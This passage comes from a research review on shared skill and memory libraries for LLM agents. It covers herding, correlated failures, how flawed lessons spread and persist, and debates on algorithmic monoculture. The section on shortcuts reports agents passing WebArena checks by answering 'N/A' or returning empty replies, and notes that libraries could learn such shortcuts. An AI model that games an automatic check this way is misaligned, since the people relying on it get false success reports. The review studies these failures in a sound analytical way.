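In *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, Song simulated cryptocurrency trading by agents that could not communicate. The agents all saw the same minute-by-minute market data and followed the same cautious limits on risk. Each agent also retrieved documents to inform its trades, and Song varied the share of those documents, ρ, that the agents had in common.

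When the agents had no documents in common, their actions had an average pairwise correlation of 0.04. The correlation increased steadily with ρ and reached 0.41 when all the documents were the same. Trades that would have partly cancelled out were now in the same direction, and the group's total position became more volatile. The agents did not become consistently more profitable, so there is little sign that they were converging on better trades.

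Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing sharing by itself. At ρ = 0, the agents had identical market data, but this produced almost no correlation. The shared documents therefore seem to account for nearly all of the increase in correlation at higher ρ.

A correlation of 0.41 is also well below 1, and agents with exactly the same documents still made many different trades. Sharing skills might produce a higher correlation than sharing documents, because a skill gives an agent instructions while a document gives it information to interpret. But the correlation might be lower among agents that repair software, because they can run the program and discover that the advice was wrong. A trader has few clear signs of a right answer and may rely heavily on what it has read.

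### When memory preserves differences

Some experiments seem to contradict the idea that memory makes agents alike. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), three agents talked for hundreds of rounds without an assigned task. Their vocabulary kept growing, but their messages soon stopped moving further in meaning from where they started. Separate conversations also stayed similar in meaning.

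When Kong and colleagues removed long-term memory from GPT-4-mini agents, separate conversations became more alike. The agents used a wider range of words, but their meaning shifted less within each conversation. The test was small, covering one model and three 200-round conversations per condition. Each agent's long-term memory was also private, and the agents could still read one another's recent messages without it. The experiment shows that sameness can have causes other than long-term memory. A single model that responded only to its own past output settled in much the same way.

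Memory had a clearer diversifying effect in a coordination game. In *Exploring the Topology and Memory of Consensus*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2026) arranged 16 agents in networks where each had three neighbors. In each round, two neighbors each chose one of ten letters and earned points if their choices matched. Agents remembered their last 2, 5 or 10 encounters. Over 432 runs of 1,600 rounds, longer memory left more letters in use at the end, both in tightly clustered networks and in more open ones.

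The memories in this game were private, and agents in different parts of a network had different experiences. An agent with a long memory kept using the letter that had worked with its neighbors, even if most of the network had switched to another. In the open networks, the share of successful matches fell from 99.6% with the shortest memory to 85.2% with the longest. This shows that different private memories can keep agents acting differently, as in the two-agent example, but it doesn't count against the claim that a shared memory makes them act alike.

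A smaller check in the same study supports that claim. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert took 240 decisions from the game, which ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, and gave the same histories to two other models. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose the same letter as Gemini 95.4% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 94.2%, where chance would give 10%. Three models from three companies behaved almost identically when they read the same memory. But the task was very simple, and a history of successes with one letter makes the next choice fairly obvious.

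### The same faulty skill in different models

Models differ much more when they use a flawed skill. In *Why Static Skill Inconsistencies Do Not Equate to Runtime Risks*, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 575 skills and confirmed 1,182 contradictions inside them. One skill's instructions describe a chart program that sorts its data before drawing, but the accompanying code never sorts it. The researchers built 49 tasks around such contradictions and ran three models on them with the original skill, with a corrected version and with no skill.

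The agents read the skill in 97.1% of runs, so exposure can't explain why their later behavior differed. The contradiction in the skill led Claude Haiku 4.5 to fail in 30% of runs, Qwen3.6-35B in 24% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 12%. DeepSeek recovered in 56% of the runs in which it encountered the contradiction. Correcting the skill raised the average task score by 0.136 for Haiku and by only 0.023 for DeepSeek.

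A shared flaw therefore does not make every agent that reads it fail, because some notice that a command has not done what the skill described and find another way. In the letter game, however, agents could not observe anything before choosing that would suggest their memory was misleading. Agents probably differ more when the task gives them a chance to catch the error than when they have only the shared text to go on.

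The three failure rates don't show whether the models failed on the same tasks. If the other two models also failed every task that DeepSeek failed, a fleet with all three would still fail together on up to 12% of tasks. If the models failed on different tasks, all three would seldom fail together. Fan and colleagues' result is encouraging for companies that mix models, but less so for a company that runs a thousand copies of one model, since those copies share whatever tendency the model has to follow bad instructions.

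The form of the skill also matters. *Harnessing LLM Agents with Skill Programs* (Liu, Ming and colleagues, 2026) describes HASP, a system in which each skill is a small program that inspects the agent's proposed next step and can replace it or add a warning to the context. On web-search questions, an agent with these programs scored 51.0%, compared with 20.5% for one that received skills only as text. About 65% of the interventions changed the agent's next action, and most of those made the agent search again when it was about to answer.

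Language models often ignore written advice, but an agent can't ignore a program that changes its action before the action takes effect. Sharing such programs should therefore make agents act more alike than sharing text does, at least when the programs are triggered. It would also give a model like DeepSeek less opportunity to work around a mistake.

### Could separate libraries end up the same?

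Agents might acquire similar skills without sharing memory. Agents that run on the same model tend to make the same mistakes and may then write similar rules to prevent them.

HASP provides some indirect support. It adds skills by studying failures, and the failures it learned to fix on web-search questions were concentrated in a few types: drawing unsupported conclusions (31.7%), confusing one person or thing with another (24.1%), and stopping before gathering enough evidence (17.8%). The most useful new skills addressed these common problems, while very specific ones helped little or did harm.

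Two companies with agents on the same model could therefore both end up with a skill for checking the evidence before answering. This conjecture about separate libraries is based on the pattern of failures in one system. Even if it is right, similar skills need not contain the same errors. Two people who write instructions for calculating net exports as a percentage of GDP will describe much the same steps, but perhaps only one will forget to multiply by 100. Separate libraries could therefore make agents similar in their general approach while leaving many of their errors independent.

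### An experiment that would settle the question

None of these experiments changes only whether agents share a skill library. Song's comes closest, but it used documents and trading decisions instead of skills and longer tasks. Comparing existing shared and private libraries would not isolate the effect of sharing either, because a shared library usually draws on more users' experience and so may be better. Agents that improve will agree more often because they are right more often.

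A fairly simple experiment could avoid this problem. Ten groups of agents would each build a library from their own sessions, using the same base model and number of sessions. The researchers would then freeze the libraries and run the model five times on each of 200 new tasks with each library, for 10,000 runs.

They could then compare pairs of runs on the same task. Each task gives 100 pairs with the same library, which represent agents that share one, and 1,125 pairs with different libraries, which represent agents that each have their own. Within each kind of pair, every library appears equally often, so the average library quality is the same for both. Because both runs in a pair are on the same task, hard tasks can't create a false difference between the two kinds.

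The most important measure would be how often both runs in a pair fail, and how often they fail with the same wrong answer. If these rates are higher for pairs that share a library than for other pairs, sharing has made the failures more correlated. The researchers should also compare the order of the agents' actions, since two agents can use the same method and get different results.

Finding no difference could mean that the agents are ignoring their libraries or that the ten libraries have become nearly identical. Another 1,000 runs without a library, five per task, would help tell which. If agents behave the same with and without a library, they are probably ignoring it, but if all ten libraries change their behavior in the same way, the libraries have probably converged.

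Repeating the experiment with a second base model would show whether mixed fleets are safer. The researchers could also plant a known error in one library and count how many agents using each model follow it on tasks where the error matters. An easier first test would be to repeat each MemBubble question with histories from users who prefer something else, and check whether answers from different histories differ more than repeated answers from the same history.

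## How wrong lessons enter a library and persist

Agents tend to follow what they retrieve, so it matters a lot whether the stored lessons are right. Many wrong lessons come from genuine attempts to learn, because it is often unclear from the record of a run why it went well or badly. A good choice can fail through bad luck, the model can attribute a failure to the wrong step, and a rule that held on one web page may not hold on the next.

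### Lessons from bad luck

In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) tested whether bad luck leads models to give bad advice. Each of the 256 invented situations had a routine job, such as exporting sales records, and two tools that cost the same. In a log of each tool's last 180 to 365 runs, the better tool succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%. A scripted agent used one of the tools, and Nakayashiki assigned the result, either success or a one-off error.

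A model then wrote a lesson from that run, using the instructions from ReasoningBank, a published memory system with separate instructions for successes and failures. Finally, a new session of the same model received the lesson, the full log and the result of the previous run, and chose a tool for the next run.

After the better tool failed by chance, the 11 models tested chose the worse tool an average of 11.6% of the time when given the lesson from that failure, compared with 0.4% when given an irrelevant note instead. The lesson added no new evidence, since the log and the failure were already in the context. The design can't separate the effect of the advice from the effect of mentioning the failure again.

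Some of this switching may have been reasonable. The lesson's effect was 18.1 percentage points in the half of the situations where the log didn't include a statement that failures were independent, so a recent failure could mean that the tool had broken. In the other half, where the log included that statement, the effect was only 4.2 points.

The average also hides large differences between models. Qwen 3.8 Max chose the worse tool 39.1% of the time after an unlucky failure, while Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never did. Each model read only its own lessons, so it is unclear whether the affected models wrote worse lessons or applied them less well. In a shared library, a model that writes its lessons carefully might still load a poorly written one from another model.

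One of Qwen's lessons was to try the other backup tool if the first one failed and the task still allowed another action. This is sensible within a single run. In the next session, however, the model applied the lesson to the first choice of a new run, where it made no sense, even though the written lesson included the condition.

Lucky successes did much less damage. After the worse tool had succeeded by chance, models chose it again 0.4% of the time with the lesson and 0.3% with the irrelevant note. But they had a log containing strong evidence against that tool, and an agent without such a log might be easier to mislead.

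Nakayashiki also tried two changes to the writing instructions. Asking the model to judge the decision by what was known beforehand lowered the 11.6% to 7.5%. Using the same instructions for successes and failures, with an option to recommend no change, lowered it to 3.1%. Nakayashiki did not test either change on a failure caused by a broken tool, where recommending no change would be a mistake.

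Even a low rate of misleading lessons could matter in a large fleet. If 1,000 agents each use a tool once a day and it works 87% of the time, about 130 runs fail daily. If one in a hundred of those failures added a misleading lesson to the shared library, every agent would receive more than one a day.

### Misread failures

Agents can also learn bad lessons from failures that are not due to luck. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, studied agents that learned only from failed runs. For each base model, they chose tasks that the model had already failed three times. The agents started with no stored experience and never saw scores or correct answers. The study covered ReasoningBank and two other systems, one that edits a skill document and one that builds up general and task-specific guidance.

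Three hired annotators compared a selection of the resulting lessons with the runs they came from. The table gives the range of error rates across 11 combinations of model, system and benchmark. One update could contain several errors.

| Error | Share of updates | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Treating a harmful step as good practice | 20–44% | An agent searched ten drawers before finding a statue on the first shelf, then ran out of steps. The lesson recommended the exhaustive search. |
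| Blaming the wrong cause | 25–53% | An agent accepted a shop category with a similar name to the one requested. The lesson recommended checking the page's labels, which the agent had already done. |
| Losing a condition | 20–35% | "Go back before a new search" became "always go back from a results page", which would prevent the agent from opening a product. |
| Giving harmful instructions | 23–43% | After three failed explanations, hand the customer to a human. |

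The last rule came from one failed phone-support conversation, and the agent cited it in two later conversations. In the first of these, a customer asked for step-by-step directions, and the agent transferred the case with six required actions undone. In the second, the agent told the customer to look for menu items, but the names it gave were internal names for diagnostic functions. It then treated the customer's confusion as a reason to give up. Both conversations failed, but nobody reran them without the rule, so they might have failed anyway.

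After learning from a failure, agents could sometimes complete the same task on a second try. They seldom got better at new tasks, and some got worse. One small model, Qwen3.5-4B, went from solving 7 of 27 new tasks on a forum website to solving 2.

Wrong lessons explain only part of this. When Zhao and colleagues kept only the lessons that people had verified, agents repaired somewhat more of their old failures in all five setups. But in four of the five, they still did no better on new tasks than agents without lessons, because many correct lessons were too specific to the original task. Learning from successful runs helped considerably more. Most libraries have some successes to learn from, so error rates in ordinary use may be lower than these.

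### One lesson and 24 failures

*Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a lesson that spoiled several tasks at once. Hippo is a memory system that runs an agent eight times on each task, compares the attempts and writes a lesson from them. One task, on a copy of the code-hosting site GitLab, was to find the repositories the user had contributed to that had more than 100 stars. The benchmark's correct answer was "N/A". In an early version of Hippo, the model that wrote the lesson could see this answer, and it wrote that the agent should return N/A if no repository passed the threshold.

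This advice is correct if taken literally, but it leaves out the hard part, which is finding the user's repositories and checking their stars. The agent retrieved the lesson for three related tasks whose correct answers were repository names. It answered N/A on all three and failed all 24 attempts, eight per task.

A later version excluded lucky successes from the comparison and stopped giving the lesson writer direct access to the correct answer. The new lesson was to open the user's own projects, sort them by stars and check the counts. The agent using this lesson succeeded in all eight attempts at the same three tasks, and at a fourth.

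Song and colleagues caution that two things changed between the versions, so the comparison can't show which change fixed the problem. The comparison also doesn't evaluate the current version of Hippo. Because it compares one lesson with another, it doesn't show how the agent would have done with no lesson.

The case still shows clearly how a shared text can make repeated attempts useless. Repetition usually helped when the agent had no memory. Across four websites, it succeeded in 64.3% of attempts on average but solved 73.6% of tasks at least once in eight tries. With the N/A lesson, the seven extra attempts on the three GitLab tasks did not help.

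### Shortcuts that pass the check

On the original GitLab task, an agent could get the right answer without doing the work. The benchmark, WebArena, accepted 7,937 of the attempts that Song and colleagues recorded. A model that reviewed the agents' steps flagged 412 of these, about 5%, as lucky. In 345 of those, the agent gave no final answer. In one, it took a single action and returned an empty reply, which the automatic check accepted as a match for N/A. Two people reviewed a sample of the flagged attempts and confirmed 86 of the 94 on which they reached a clear, shared verdict.

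A library that learns from every run that passes would learn from these too. When Song and colleagues replaced the reviewing model with plain pass-or-fail labels, success fell on all five websites, by 1.8 to 8.5 points. The largest drop was on the map site, which had the most N/A cases. The change also removed the written explanations of failures, which may account for some of the loss.

Suppose an honest strategy passes a share h of the test tasks, and the correct answer is N/A on a share p of them. An agent that always answers N/A passes a share p, so this shortcut scores higher than the honest strategy whenever p is greater than h. If the tasks are easy and h is 90%, N/A would have to be the correct answer to more than 90% of them, which is unlikely. If they are hard and h is 30%, anything above 30% is enough. A shortcut can therefore beat an honest strategy most easily on the tasks that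 agents usually fail, and those are the tasks for which people most want new skills.

A validation step like SkillClaw's, which keeps whichever version does better, offers little protection unless the judge examines how the agent reached its answer. Similarly, a library that promoted procedures with high customer ratings could teach every agent to give needless refunds, as Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent did.

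### How an error can survive deletion

An administrator who finds a bad lesson will naturally delete it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, explain why that may not be enough. They describe a process called error reproduction, in which a wrong lesson shapes a run and a model later writes the same error into a new lesson. It could happen with the missing multiplication by 100 like this:

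1. The library contains a lesson to calculate net exports as a percentage of GDP by dividing one by the other.
2. An agent follows the lesson and enters 0.03 in a column of percentages, where the correct figure is 3.
3. The system stores a record of the run, including the calculation.
4. A model reads this record along with others and writes a new lesson, which is to enter trade balances as decimals.

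The model in step 4 may never have seen the first lesson. If the administrator deletes that lesson, the second one remains. Even if the administrator deletes both, a model could write a third from the stored run. To remove the error completely, the administrator would need to know which lessons each run had loaded and which runs each lesson came from.

Wang and colleagues break the risk into three probabilities. The first, q, is the chance that the records behind a new lesson include a run that had loaded a flawed lesson. If they do, α is the chance that the new lesson is also flawed, and η is the chance that the library then accepts it. The chance of all three is qαη. If q is 50%, α is 40% and η is 50%, the result is 10%, so a library whose models draft 20 lessons a week would gain about two such lessons a week. Excluding suspect runs lowers q, and stricter validation lowers η. The formula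 does not show how much the old lesson contributed, since some of the new lessons would have been flawed without it.

The evidence that harmful lessons give rise to more harmful lessons in practice is fairly weak. Wang and colleagues flagged a lesson as harmful if the agent's success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the lesson than on other tasks. In most of the six settings, lessons with a flagged ancestor were more likely to be flagged themselves, by as much as 55 points. But a good lesson about a hard kind of task will be retrieved on many tasks the agent fails, as will its descendants, and they may all be flagged without doing any harm. The researchers acknowledge that the pattern does not establish a cause, and they lack the group sizes needed to judge how reliable it is.

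In a separate test on 30 tasks, an agent succeeded 40% of the time with correct skills, 23% with none and 20% with deliberately wrong ones. It completed about one fewer task with wrong skills than with none. The test did not measure whether the wrong skills led to new wrong ones.

Ganesh and colleagues' hiring panels are a closer parallel, because a planted bias persisted there after the instruction that produced it was gone. But nobody has yet planted an error in a skill library, deleted it, and counted the skills derived from it.

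### Keeping the records and discarding the lessons

Wang and colleagues propose a design called Anti-Persistence, which stores records of runs and their results but no lessons. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar runs and either reads them directly or has a model write guidance from them. This guidance can be a set of useful actions, a broader plan or a list of mistakes to avoid, and the system discards it when the task ends.

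To choose among these four options, the system averages how well each worked on similar tasks, with a small penalty for the extra model call. It then adds a bonus of 0.5√(ln N / n), where N is the number of similar past attempts it looks at and n is the number that used the option. The bonus is larger for options with few attempts, so the system is less likely to abandon an option after a couple of unlucky results.

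The researchers tested the design with three open-weight models on household, shopping and science tasks. The agents practiced for ten rounds of 50 tasks and then attempted new tasks.

| What the agent kept | Average success on new tasks |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons | 49.0% |
| Records and lessons | 49.3% |
| Records | 53.5% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 59.9% |

On average, agents with stored lessons did better than agents with no memory, so these results don't support abandoning memory. But agents with both records and lessons did worse than agents with records alone.

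A more direct comparison changed only whether the system discarded the guidance or stored it for later tasks. On household tasks, storing it lowered Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 54.7% to 26.7%, and Qwen3-Coder-Next's from 96.0% to 92.7%. The agents could have done worse because they reproduced errors in the stored guidance, or because the guidance was correct but did not fit the new task.

Anti-Persistence does not stop errors from passing through the stored records. In a shared library, it might be less helpful than these results suggest, because agents with the same base model could draw the same wrong conclusion from the same records every time. It also loses the benefit of lessons that someone has carefully checked.

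### Information cascades

A wrong lesson can also last because many agents appear to confirm it. *A Simple Model of Herd Behavior* (Banerjee, 1992) and *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) show that sensible people who see one another's choices can likewise all settle on the wrong one. An information cascade starts when the earlier choices are such strong evidence that each newcomer does best to copy them, whatever their own evidence suggests.

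Suppose agents must choose between procedures A and B, and each is equally likely to be the better one. Every agent runs a private test that is right 70% of the time, then records its choice in the library, but not its test result. If the evidence is evenly balanced, the agent follows its own test.

Procedure B is better, but the first agent's test happens to favor A, so the agent chooses A. The second agent's test also favors A, and it makes the same choice. The third agent's test favors B, but it can infer from the two earlier choices that both earlier tests favored A. Those two tests outweigh its own, so it chooses A too. The fourth agent learns nothing from the third's choice, because the third would have chosen A whatever its test showed. The fourth is therefore in the same position as the third and, like every agent after it, chooses A whatever its own test shows.

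Two tests in favor of A make it 84% likely that A is better, since 0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) ≈ 0.84. After 1,000 agents have chosen A, the probability is still 84%, because the last 998 choices added no information. Anyone who treated the entries as 1,000 independent confirmations would be almost certain that A is better, despite the 16% chance that it isn't. If the agents had recorded their test results instead of their choices, the majority would almost certainly have been right.

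Unlike the agents in this model, real agents also find out whether the procedure they chose works. They will probably notice if A fails badly, but if A works tolerably well, they may never discover that B is better, because nobody tries B.

Cascades are also easy to break. If someone adds a single test result favoring B to the library, the next agent whose own test favors B has two tests on each side and will follow its own. This is a good reason to store each lesson with its evidence. But the evidence must be labeled clearly. Nakayashiki's models may have given an unlucky failure too much weight because they saw it twice, in the previous run's report and again in the lesson.

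### Finding and removing bad lessons

Libraries can get worse as they grow. Song and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol a long series of coding tasks and regularly tested it on the first 50 tasks and on 50 it had never seen. With ReasoningBank and another system, Agent Workflow Memory, the agent improved at first but eventually did worse than without memory. Useful entries may have become harder to retrieve among the new ones, or flawed lessons may have built up.

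After 400 tasks, ReasoningBank held 665 entries, Agent Workflow Memory 270 and Hippo 83. Hippo compares each new lesson with related ones, records when each lesson applies and deletes the lessons it replaces. It scored 86% on the early tasks and 82% on the unseen ones. A version of Hippo that only added lessons scored 72% and 66%.

Giving an agent more freedom to edit its lessons can hurt its performance. On web tasks, the agent scored 64.2% without memory, 70.1% when Hippo only added lessons and 72.9% when it could also delete them. When the model could freely rewrite and merge old lessons, the score fell to 54.6%. Each rewrite may have dropped more of the conditions under which a lesson was true, though the experiment did not test this.

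Deleting the right lessons is also difficult. Wang and colleagues tested a version of AutoRefine, a system that periodically removes the lowest-scoring fifth of lessons among those with enough uses to judge. A lesson's score depends on how often agents loaded it and how often those runs succeeded. Across six settings, AutoRefine did worse than a plain store of lessons in four and better in one. It also retrieved and wrote lessons differently, so the deletions may not be the cause. But the score doesn't account for task difficulty, so it can rank a useless lesson for easy tasks above a helpful lesson for hard ones.

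Paired attempts like those used by Dong and colleagues avoid this problem. Looking for skills that seem out of place would not work, since nearly all the harmful skills Dong and colleagues found suited the task.

Small harms take many runs to detect. By the usual statistical standards, reliably detecting a fall in the success rate from 80% to 75% takes about 1,100 runs with the skill and 1,100 without it. A single user might never collect that many. But if 1,000 agents each do one job a day and use the skill for 30% of those jobs, an administrator could withhold it from a random half of the jobs that would use it and have enough data in about a week.

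## The arguments about algorithmic monoculture

Researchers argued about shared algorithms well before agents had skill libraries. Their examples mostly come from hiring and lending, where many companies buy software from the same few vendors. Some of the arguments apply to skill libraries with little change, but others depend on features of the job market that most agent work lacks.

### A better ranking can lead to worse hires

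Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can do harm even when conditions stay the same. People usually worry that it will fail everyone at once when conditions change. In the paper's model, two firms each hire one person. Each firm can rank the candidates itself or use a more accurate shared ranking. The firms hire in random order, and the second takes its favorite of the remaining candidates.

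Suppose there are three candidates, one good and two weak. The common ranking puts the good candidate first with probability 0.6, and each firm's private ranking does so with probability 0.5. Otherwise the good candidate is equally likely to come second or third. Errors in the private rankings are independent.

If both firms use the common ranking, they hire its top two candidates. They miss the good candidate only when he or she ranks third, which has probability 0.2, so one of them makes the good hire with probability 0.8.

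If both firms use private rankings, the first firm hires the good candidate with probability 0.5. Otherwise it hires a weak candidate, and the second firm chooses between the good candidate and the other weak one. The second firm then hires the good candidate if its ranking puts that candidate first (0.5), or second behind the weak candidate already hired (0.25 × 0.5), which gives a probability of 0.625. The probability that either firm hires the good candidate is therefore 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.625 = 0.8125.

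The table gives one firm's chance of hiring the good candidate, averaged over hiring first and hiring second.

| This firm's ranking | Other firm uses the common ranking | Other firm uses a private ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 40.0% | 47.5% |
| Private | 37.5% | 40.6% |

Each firm does better with the common ranking, whatever the other firm does. But when both use it, each has a 40.0% chance of hiring the good candidate, compared with 40.6% if both used private rankings. The loss falls on whichever firm hires second. If the first firm missed the good candidate, the common ranking was wrong, and a second firm using the same ranking finds that candidate only half the time. With a separate private ranking, it would do so 62.5% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess's paradox, in which a new road slows every driver's journey because each driver sensibly chooses to use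 it.

The chance that someone hires the good candidate is highest, at 85%, when one firm uses the common ranking and the other uses a private one. In this example, such a split is best whenever the common ranking is more accurate than the private ones but still imperfect. Neither firm wants to be the one using a private ranking, though, because its own chance of hiring the good candidate would be only 37.5%.

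The example works only if the common ranking's accuracy falls in a fairly narrow range. When private rankings are right half the time, the common ranking must be right between about 55.6% and 62.5% of the time for both firms to choose it and end up worse off than with private rankings. Below that range, a firm does better using its private ranking when its rival uses the common one. Above it, the two firms do better sharing the common ranking than using private ones.

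Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that such a range exists for any level of private accuracy, provided two conditions hold. For the first, take two independent rankings of equal accuracy, π and σ, and consider only the cases in which they disagree about who is best. The candidate that π puts first must still be better on average than the one it puts second:

E[π₁ − π₂ | π₁ ≠ σ₁] > 0

π₁ and π₂ are the true values of the candidates that π ranks first and second, and σ₁ is the true value of the candidate that σ ranks first. When this holds, a firm that hires second prefers a fresh ranking to an equally accurate one that its rival has already used. The second condition is that a firm hiring second does better if the first firm used a less accurate ranking, because the best candidate is then more likely to be still available.

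These conditions hold in some standard models of ranking errors but not all. In the Plackett–Luce model, where a firm in effect picks candidates one at a time and better candidates are more likely to be picked next, sharing a ranking makes no difference. With 15 candidates and a particular distribution of errors, a firm can even do better with its rival's ranking than with an equally accurate one of its own.

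The losses in the paper's numerical examples are also small. One is about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, by the philosopher Brian Hedden and Raghavan (2026), points to a general limit on such losses, which builds on work by Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos. If firms are free to choose between shared and independent rankings, the overall result is at worst half as good as the best possible one, and usually much closer to it.

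### From firms to agents

The closest parallel among agents is a joint search. Suppose a program crashes because of a fault in one of three files, and two agents can each examine one file. A popular debugging skill picks the right file first 60% of the time, and each agent's own method does so 50% of the time. If the second agent skips the file the first has taken, the probabilities are the same as in the hiring example. The agents find the fault 80% of the time with the popular skill and 81.25% with their own methods.

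Sharing a skill lowers the chance of finding the fault much more if neither agent knows what the other is doing. Two agents with the popular skill examine the same file, so the second adds nothing and they find the fault 60% of the time. Two agents with their own methods find it 75% of the time, because the search fails only if both are wrong. One agent of each kind would find it 80% of the time.

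In most agents' jobs, however, one agent's success takes nothing away from another's. If 1,000 agents each prepare a different spreadsheet, a shared skill that works 60% of the time produces 600 correct spreadsheets on average, and private methods that work half the time produce 500, whether or not the failures coincide. The paradox in Kleinberg and Raghavan's model therefore does not arise, though failures may still be harder to deal with if they happen together.

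The incentives differ too. Two competing firms can't easily agree that one of them will use the worse ranking, but a company that runs both agents can give the popular skill to only one of them. The dilemma is more likely to arise on a public marketplace, where each user picks the skill that works best for them and nobody is responsible for the variety of skills in use.

The model also overstates how alike shared methods are and how independent private ones are. Song's simulated traders made different trades even when they read the same documents, and agents built on the same base model tend to share mistakes even without a common skill.

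Finally, a good skill may be too useful for the paradox to occur. In the hiring example, the firms no longer lose by sharing if the common ranking is more than 12.5 points better than the private ones. Curated skills raised pass rates in SkillsBench by 16.6 points on average. The comparison is loose because a pass rate is not the accuracy of a ranking, but it suggests that refusing to share a good skill would often do more harm than good.

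### Failing the same person every time

Kleinberg and Raghavan consider the losses to firms that use a shared algorithm. In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) consider the people whom algorithms evaluate. They use the term outcome homogenization for cases where every system fails the same person. Their component-sharing hypothesis is that this happens more often when the systems are built from the same components.

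To measure it, they divide how often all the systems fail the same person by how often this would happen if their failures were independent. For k systems with failure rates f₁ to fₖ, the ratio is:

H = P(all k systems fail the same person) / (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₖ)

Suppose two systems each misjudge two people out of four. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 25% of people. If they misjudge the same two people, both are wrong about 50%, and H is 2. If they misjudge different people, they are never wrong about the same person, and H is 0.

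Beaumaster and Schrater's Hanabi figures are ratios of this kind, and differences in difficulty accounted for most of the excess. A value of H above 1 therefore does not show that a shared component caused the excess. The ratio is also hard to compare between accurate and inaccurate systems, because its maximum is 2 for two systems that each fail half the time and 100 for two that each fail 1% of the time.

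To address the problem of causes, Bommasani and colleagues compared systems that shared more with systems that shared less. In their first set of tests, they used census and credit records to train models for different predictions, such as whether a person had a job and whether that person had health insurance. The models learned from records of either the same people or different people from the same population.

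Across three datasets and four types of model, training models on data from the same people usually produced a higher H, though the difference shrank as the datasets grew. The models' individual error rates were almost identical in the two conditions, so testing each model separately would not have revealed the difference. Testing each agent separately would also fail to reveal the difference between the two fleets of 1,000 agents described earlier.

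The second set of tests, on sharing a base model, gave mixed results. Two of the tasks were detecting earrings and detecting necklaces in photographs of celebrities. The researchers built some classifiers on CLIP, a large model trained on images and text from the web, and trained others from scratch on the celebrity photographs. The classifiers trained from scratch had more failures in common than those built on CLIP, which was the opposite of what the researchers expected. They guess that the classifiers trained from scratch all learned the quirks of one narrow set of photographs, while CLIP was trained on a much wider range.

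Agents without a shared library can still fail on the same tasks if they all have the same bad habit from their base model. A shared skill that corrects the habit could make their methods more alike while reducing the number of tasks on which they all fail.

A test on language tasks suggests that the amount of shared material is also a poor guide to how alike failures will be. The researchers adapted one base model to four tasks in three ways. Failures were most alike when the researchers left the model unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its output. Retraining all of the model's parameters made the failures less alike, and retraining fewer than 0.1% of them had about the same effect. A small difference in a skill can matter as much, as the missing multiplication by 100 did.

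Kleinberg and Raghavan define monoculture as many decision-makers using the same algorithm. Two agents with different base models and tools would not meet that definition even if they loaded identical skills. Bommasani and colleagues extend the term to systems that are similar because of how people built them. A skill library fits this broader definition because agents that load the same skill share part of their decision-making.

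None of the paper's experiments involved skills, but the hypothesis is easier to test with skills than with training data. Training data permanently changes a model's weights, while a skill has an effect only when an agent loads it, so researchers can withhold the skill and see whether the joint failures go away. Finding out who shares what is harder. Bommasani and colleagues note that outsiders often can't tell which companies rely on the same components, and they suggest that a high H could itself justify requiring companies to disclose those components. Disclosure would be useful for skills too, given how many of them are copies.

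### Who loses out

Creel and Hellman (2022) make the moral argument against monoculture in *The Algorithmic Leviathan*. They argue that an employer who rejects someone for an arbitrary reason does not necessarily wrong that person. Suppose a hiring algorithm marks down graduates of one college because the few in its training data happened to be poor employees. The graduates can apply elsewhere if only one company uses the algorithm, but they may be unable to find work at all if every company does.

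Being shut out of so many opportunities is a serious harm that needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule has none. Creel and Hellman add that even a rule that helps employers may not be justified if it excludes the same people everywhere. The usual tests of fairness between races or sexes would not necessarily detect the problem, because the excluded people may have little else in common. Other scholars have raised similar concerns, which *Algorithmic Pluralism* (2023) groups under the names systemic exclusion, outcome homogenization and algorithmic blackballing.

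Hedden and Raghavan reply that a shared algorithm does not change the number of jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms use one ranking or 90. Rejection by one firm doesn't imply rejection by the next, even when both use the same ranking, because the first firm has hired its favorite and the runner-up is now the top remaining candidate. Different rankings can also leave someone out for no good reason, since a candidate whom every firm ranks second may never get an offer.

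Different rankings also may not spread unemployment more evenly over time. Suppose one firm ranks three candidates A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A. The firms hire A and C, and B goes without a job. If both firms reverse their rankings the next year, they hire A and C again. If they had shared one ranking and reversed it, the candidate who went without a job in the first year would have been ranked first in the second.

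These replies work well for hiring, but they depend on the number of jobs being fixed, and many of the decisions that companies hand to agents have no such limit. Suppose several online shops give their support agents the same skill for spotting refund fraud, and the skill mistakes students who live at one address for one person making repeated claims. Every shop will refuse those students refunds, and no other customer will get the money instead. If the shops used different checks, a student refused by one shop might well get a refund from another.

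Hedden and Raghavan accept that a shared ranking can exclude more people when the rewards are not exclusive, as with film awards, where every jury can choose the same actor. Creel and Hellman's argument is therefore stronger for refunds, insurance claims and similar decisions than for the hiring cases that made it well known. But a lost refund matters less than a lost career, and Creel and Hellman say that the seriousness of the harm depends on what people are shut out of.

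Hedden and Raghavan also point out that monoculture has an advantage, since a single algorithm is easier to check for bias. This applies to a central library, where an administrator who finds the mistake about student addresses can correct it for every shop at once. It applies much less to a public marketplace, where nobody can correct every copy.

### Gaming a single test

A shared algorithm also means that all applicants face the same test. Hedden and Raghavan consider the worry that applicants will learn to raise their scores without becoming better at the job. When employers use different tests, a trick that works on one may do nothing on the others, while real improvement raises every score a little. When they all use the same test, the trick can help an applicant more than real improvement does.

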